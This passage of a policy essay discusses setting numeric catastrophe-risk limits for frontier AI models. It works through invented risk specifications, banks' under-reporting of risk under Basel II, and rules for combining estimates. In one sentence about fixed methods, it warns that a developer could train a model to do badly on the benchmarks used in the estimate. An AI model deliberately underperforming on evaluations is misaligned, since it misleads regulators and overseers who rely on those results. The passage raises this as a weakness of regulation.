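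The capability thresholds in developers' own frameworks don't fill this gap. Ziosi and colleagues find that some developers treat a threshold as a point at which to stop, while others treat it as a trigger for stronger safeguards. They also find that developers often leave out the safety margin. Older industries do have numeric limits. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. In American aviation, the regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

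So frontier developers currently choose both the criterion and how to show they meet it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes their biological risk evaluations hard to compare. Martino Lena adds that nobody requires developers to disclose such choices as decisions, for example the choice of when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. A published list of choice points would similarly make visible the choices behind a risk estimate.

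### Applying a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year

Suppose a regulator allowed an annual probability of catastrophe of at most 1 in 10,000. The 36 invented results combine options for scenarios, baseline, dependence and pooling. Four of them fall under this limit.

| Scenarios | Pooling | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | Median | 0.0020% |
| One | Geometric mean | 0.0021% |
| Three | Median | 0.0060% |
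| Three | Geometric mean | 0.0062% |

All four compare the new model with those already on the market, and all four treat the steps of the attack as independent.

The starting specification gave an absolute risk of 0.02%, twice the limit. Switching the baseline to models on the market lowers it to 0.002%, a fifth of the limit, and no other single change brings it below the limit. The highest result (2.9%) needs three changes to fall below the limit: to the baseline, the dependence and the pooling rule. Of the specifications that fail, 14 would pass after one change and another 14 after two. Half of all specifications therefore either pass already or would pass after one defensible change.

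In this example, changing the scenario set triples the estimate but never changes whether it is below the limit. It would at a limit of 1 in 20,000, because the two results with three scenarios would no longer be below it. The choices that most affect the spread are not always the ones that determine whether a result is below a particular limit, so an analyst should report both sets of choices.

The wording of the rule matters more than any of these choices. If the regulator specifies absolute risk, 12 specifications remain. They span a factor of 146, but even the lowest is twice the limit, so the analyst can ignore the spread when judging compliance. If the regulator instead specifies risk above that of models on the market, 12 specifications also remain and their spread is about as wide, but four of them pass, so the developer's choices decide the outcome.

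### Why 4 in 36 is not a probability

Four of the 36 specifications, or 11%, meet the limit, but this share depends on how finely the analyst divided the options, so it should not be read as the model's chance of meeting the limit. The geometric mean gives an estimate only 4% higher than the median does here, so she could reasonably drop it as redundant. Two of the remaining 24 specifications then pass, or 8%. If she instead keeps the geometric mean and drops the comparison with a world without AI, because it differs little from absolute risk, 4 of 24 pass, or 17%.

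Equal counting also treats every specification as equally likely to be right, which no one has argued. Some specifications differ in a belief about the world, such as whether the steps of an attack share a cause, and an analyst could in principle say how likely that belief is to be true. Others differ in their baseline, which only changes the question being asked, so it makes no sense to assign a probability to one baseline being true.

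Each specification's result is also uncertain. Suppose each result is the median of a roughly lognormal distribution whose 90% range covers two orders of magnitude, as was typical for Righetti's reviewers. The lowest result, 0.002%, then leaves about a 1 in 8 chance that the risk exceeds the 0.01% limit. For the 0.006% result, the chance is more than 1 in 3. The starting specification's result, 0.02%, is above the limit, but there is still a 31% chance that the risk is below it.

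The count is still useful because it measures how many of the listed analyses give a convenient answer. It is best to report it with the analyses themselves, because a regulator who sees only "11%" can't tell which assumption to dispute, such as the market baseline used in all four passing results.

### Opportunity and intent

A developer that publishes 0.002% has chosen one of the lowest of the 36 results. The multiverse analysis can't show whether the developer tried all 36 and picked a favorable one, or believes, with good reason, that a release decision should depend on how much the release adds to the risk.

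Estimates can differ widely even when analysts have no motive to skew them. The teams that analysed the ammonia plant had nothing to gain from a low number, yet their estimates for a typical accident differed 44-fold. Readers therefore cannot infer bad faith from the width of a curve alone.

A pattern across several developers would be more informative than a single case. If three developers each picked one of the 36 specifications at random, all three would get an estimate below the limit about once in 729 tries. But developers don't choose at random, and they might all follow the same published guide. Showing that they chose specifications to get an estimate below the limit would require evidence that their choices vary with what they stand to gain. The best-studied example of this comes from banking.

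### What banks did with their own risk models

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under the Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, banks could use their own models, once supervisors had approved them, to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. Lower estimates let a bank hold less capital, which is costly. The banks were in a similar position to an AI developer that estimates its own risk and must stay under a limit.

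To check how much the banks' models disagreed, the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, had 32 large banks rate the same borrowers for *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013). In the most extreme cases, the differences were enough to move a bank's capital ratio from the 10% benchmark to roughly 8% or 12%, though most banks were within one percentage point of the benchmark. The banks largely agreed about which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about the overall level of risk.

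That exercise showed that banks had the opportunity to underestimate risk. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) provides evidence that they also had a motive. It compared German banks' estimates with what later happened to the loans. The banks moved to the model-based approach in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the old and new rules. An earlier version of the paper reports that the models' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often than the others, even though the rules counted them as safer. Banks with more to gain from low estimates under-reported more.

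The higher interest the banks charged on these loans is the most telling detail. They had apparently recognised the extra risk when they set their prices but left it out of the figures they gave the supervisor. An honest modelling error would have affected both the prices and the figures.

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) finds a similar pattern in banks' trading. Banks report a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100, and supervisors count the days when losses exceed it. Losses exceeded the reported level more often in the quarter after a bank's capital fell. Turbulent markets could explain some of this by both shrinking a bank's capital and making its models less accurate. But the researchers also found supporting evidence at a point where the rules abruptly change how much a bank can expect to gain from under-reporting,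 and turbulence alone wouldn't explain that.

Banks did this with much less room to vary their estimates than an AI developer would have. Capital ratios of 8% and 12% differ by a factor of 1.5, while the invented multiverse spans a factor of 1,459. The banks also knew that defaults and trading losses would eventually expose a bad estimate. It would be surprising if AI developers under the same pressure behaved better, though nobody has yet tested this.

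### Evidence that could reveal motivated choices in AI

Comparing predictions with outcomes exposed the banks, but it is nearly useless for rare catastrophes. A trading model that works properly produces two or three bad days a year, so a supervisor can spot a faulty one fairly soon. Murray and colleagues observe that the recent lack of biological attacks sets an upper bound on that risk. The bound is loose, because n years without an event show only that the annual probability is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence and if conditions stay the same. Fifty years without an event give a bound of 6%, and confirming a limit of 1 in 10,000 this way would take about 30,000 years.

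Parts of a risk model are easier to test. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking single assumptions against randomised trials, such as those that measure how much an AI model helps novices. If a developer's assumed success rates were repeatedly lower than the rates in later trials, and the gap was largest for the models it most wanted to release, the pattern would resemble the one in German lending.

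Regulators could also look for an equivalent of the interest rates, a place where the developer has to rely on its own honest estimate. Internal security budgets, insurance applications and board briefings might contain such estimates. A developer that tells the regulator the risk is 0.002% but plans internally around 0.2% should have to explain the difference. It should also have to explain changing its baseline in the month when the old one would have blocked a release, although a rival may really have launched a strong model that month. Drafts and discarded estimates would help regulators judge whether a rival's launch prompted the change, and in Europe the AI Office could try to obtain them with its power to demand documents.

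### Rules for reaching a verdict from many estimates

A regulator who receives a whole curve still has to decide whether the risk is below the limit. Suppose the rule applies only to the risk a model adds beyond that of models already on the market, which leaves 12 results, from 0.002% to 0.29%. Her decision then depends on how she combines those results.

| Decision rule | Figure to compare with 0.01% | Verdict |
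|---|---|---|
| Any specification the developer prefers | 0.002% | Under |
| 95th percentile of that same specification | 0.02% | Over |
| Average, equal weights | 0.048% | Over |
| Average, 80% weight on each lower option | 0.0135% | Over |
| Average, 90% weight on each lower option | 0.0061% | Under |
| Highest defensible estimate | 0.29% | Over |

**The highest defensible estimate** suits a limit meant to protect the public, because showing that a risk is below a limit requires an upper bound. Under this rule, developers gain nothing by adding analysis options that give low estimates. But a single far-fetched option can block a release, so people will argue over which options are defensible, and critics have a reason to add ones that give high estimates.

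Developers can also use the rule to size the safety margin that the EU Code requires. The highest of the 12 results is 146 times the lowest. A developer that reports the lowest would therefore need it to be at most 1/146 of the limit, or about 7 in 10 million, for every listed alternative to pass too. Few developers could honestly claim a risk that low today.

Comparing **an upper percentile** of a single specification with the limit accounts for the experts' uncertainty about their numbers. When their ranges span two orders of magnitude, that percentile is ten times the median, and none of the original 36 specifications passes. The rule is simple to apply, and bank and insurance supervisors routinely use percentiles. But the developer still makes the modelling choices and can also lower the percentile by recruiting experts who give narrow ranges.

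**A weighted average** uses all the specifications, so the most extreme one doesn't determine the result alone. Jackson and colleagues favour maintaining several models and describe *Bayesian model averaging*, a method meteorologists use that gives more weight to models that have predicted well. Meteorologists can check their models against the weather every day, but AI risk analysts have no such record and must choose the weights by judgment.

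At each choice point, the table's two weighted rows put most of the weight on the lower option (one scenario, independent steps, the median) and the rest on the higher one (three scenarios, a shared cause, the arithmetic mean). Raising the weight on the lower options from 80% to 90% changes the verdict, and no expert could confidently defend 90% over 80%. It is also odd to assign a probability to a pooling rule, because the rule isn't a claim about the world. Averaging therefore seems better for exploring a risk than for enforcing a limit.

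Under **a fixed method**, the regulator prescribes the target, the scenarios, the treatment of dependence and the pooling rule for every developer. Jackson and colleagues expect that thresholds registered in advance will need simpler and more repeatable models than exploratory work does. The drawbacks are that any mistake in the method affects every developer's estimate, and that developers will learn to lower the official number without lowering the risk, for instance by training a model to do badly on the benchmarks used in the estimate.

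Bank supervisors eventually combined a fixed method with the banks' own models. Under the reforms agreed in 2017, a bank may still use its models to calculate its risk-weighted assets, which determine its required capital, but the total must be at least 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. Similarly, an AI regulator could use a cautious standard method to decide whether risk is below the limit, and require the developer to publish its curve alongside the result. That looks like the most workable of these rules, because disputes about the curve could improve the method over time without delaying every decision.

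Publishing the curve creates a legal risk for the developer, because anyone who sues could quote a 2.9% result against it, however many caveats surround the number. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested legal safe harbours for this kind of disclosure. They also thought that a risk model's structure is often more useful to share than its parameter values, and less sensitive. A developer could probably publish the list of options and the verdict under each, even if it gave the biological details only to a trusted body.

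### Belief and Plausibility

All of these rules reduce what is known to a single probability. In his May 2026 brief, Lohn recommends two further measures. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and *Plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. His example is a die with three hidden faces and three visible ones, one with a star and two blank. The Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one face is known to have a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden faces could have stars too. Someone asked for a probability might say 1/3, based on the visible faces. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, which a single probability doesn't show.

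Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe and assign the rest of their confidence to no catastrophe. They agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is the weight on conflict, where one expert is right about catastrophe only if the other is wrong. *Yager's rule* counts this weight as ignorance, while *Dempster's rule* removes it and divides the other weights by 0.71 so that they sum to 1. Lohn also considers cases where the experts' remaining doubt is pure ignorance, or where the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable.

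| What the experts' remaining doubt means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The same two experts' judgments can yield a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, a tenfold range, depending on the rule used to combine them. Lohn calls the variety of combination rules an important shortcoming, and a multiverse analysis would treat the rule as one more choice to vary.

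Belief and Plausibility also work badly as a pass-or-fail test. To get the Plausibility of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, an analyst needs evidence against it with a combined strength of more than 99.99%. If each expert is 30% reliable, that takes 26 independent experts who are all certain that no catastrophe will happen. Experts on the subject read the same papers, so no AI developer could assemble such a panel, and a regulator who applied this test would reject every model.

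The two measures are more useful when the regulator applies them to the developer's claim. Suppose she rates the strength of the evidence that the risk is below the limit at 0.1, and the strength of the evidence that it isn't at 0.1 as well. The claim then has a Belief of 0.1 and a Plausibility of 0.9, and most of the evidence needed to settle it is missing. Lohn's formula divides the evidence for the claim by all the evidence, which gives a probability of 50%. A regulator who saw only the 50% might think there was strong, evenly balanced evidence on both sides.

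### Whether a wide spread makes limits useless

One objection is that a limit is of little use if estimates differ a thousandfold. A developer might add that regulators shouldn't restrict a product based on such uncertain numbers.

A specific rule removes some of the uncertainty, and the rest matters only when the limit falls inside the remaining spread of estimates. With absolute risk as the target, all 12 invented results exceeded the limit despite their 146-fold spread. Every team's estimate likewise put the ammonia plant's risk to its neighbours above the Dutch limit.

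When it does, the estimates can still guide decisions. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may disagree greatly about annual damage but agree that safeguard A does more good than B, and B more than C. They consider such agreement a positive signal that may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. The banks' similar rankings of borrowers support their point. In a purely multiplicative model, the agreement is automatic because a safeguard that halves one factor halves all 36 results, whatever the analyst's other choices.

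But the ranking of safeguards can flip when they act on different scenarios. Suppose safeguard A halves the risk from lone attackers, and safeguard B removes 80% of the risk from larger groups and accidents. An analyst who modelled only lone attackers would find that A halves the total risk and B does nothing. If she modelled lone attackers, larger groups and accidents as equally likely, A would remove 17% of the total and B would remove 53%. She should therefore recalculate the ranking under every specification, as she does the estimate, before calling it robust.

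A ranking also can't show that a risk is low enough, because this year's model can be safer than last year's while both are over the limit. Some European transport rules use a relative standard, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as requiring a new system to add no risk beyond the existing state of the art. This avoids much of the spread, because any factor that affects both systems equally cancels out. For AI, however, it would let a high risk persist as long as new systems didn't increase it.

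Whether a wide spread justifies restricting a model depends on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator must show that the model is over the limit, the spread protects the developer, who can always find a specification that passes. It counts against release if the developer must show that the model is under the limit. The EU Code, as written, takes this second approach, since a developer may proceed only after finding the risks acceptable with a margin for uncertainty. This can keep useful models off the market, including some that are safe. The developer can narrow the spread by paying for trials and expert panels to resolve the choices that affect the verdict.
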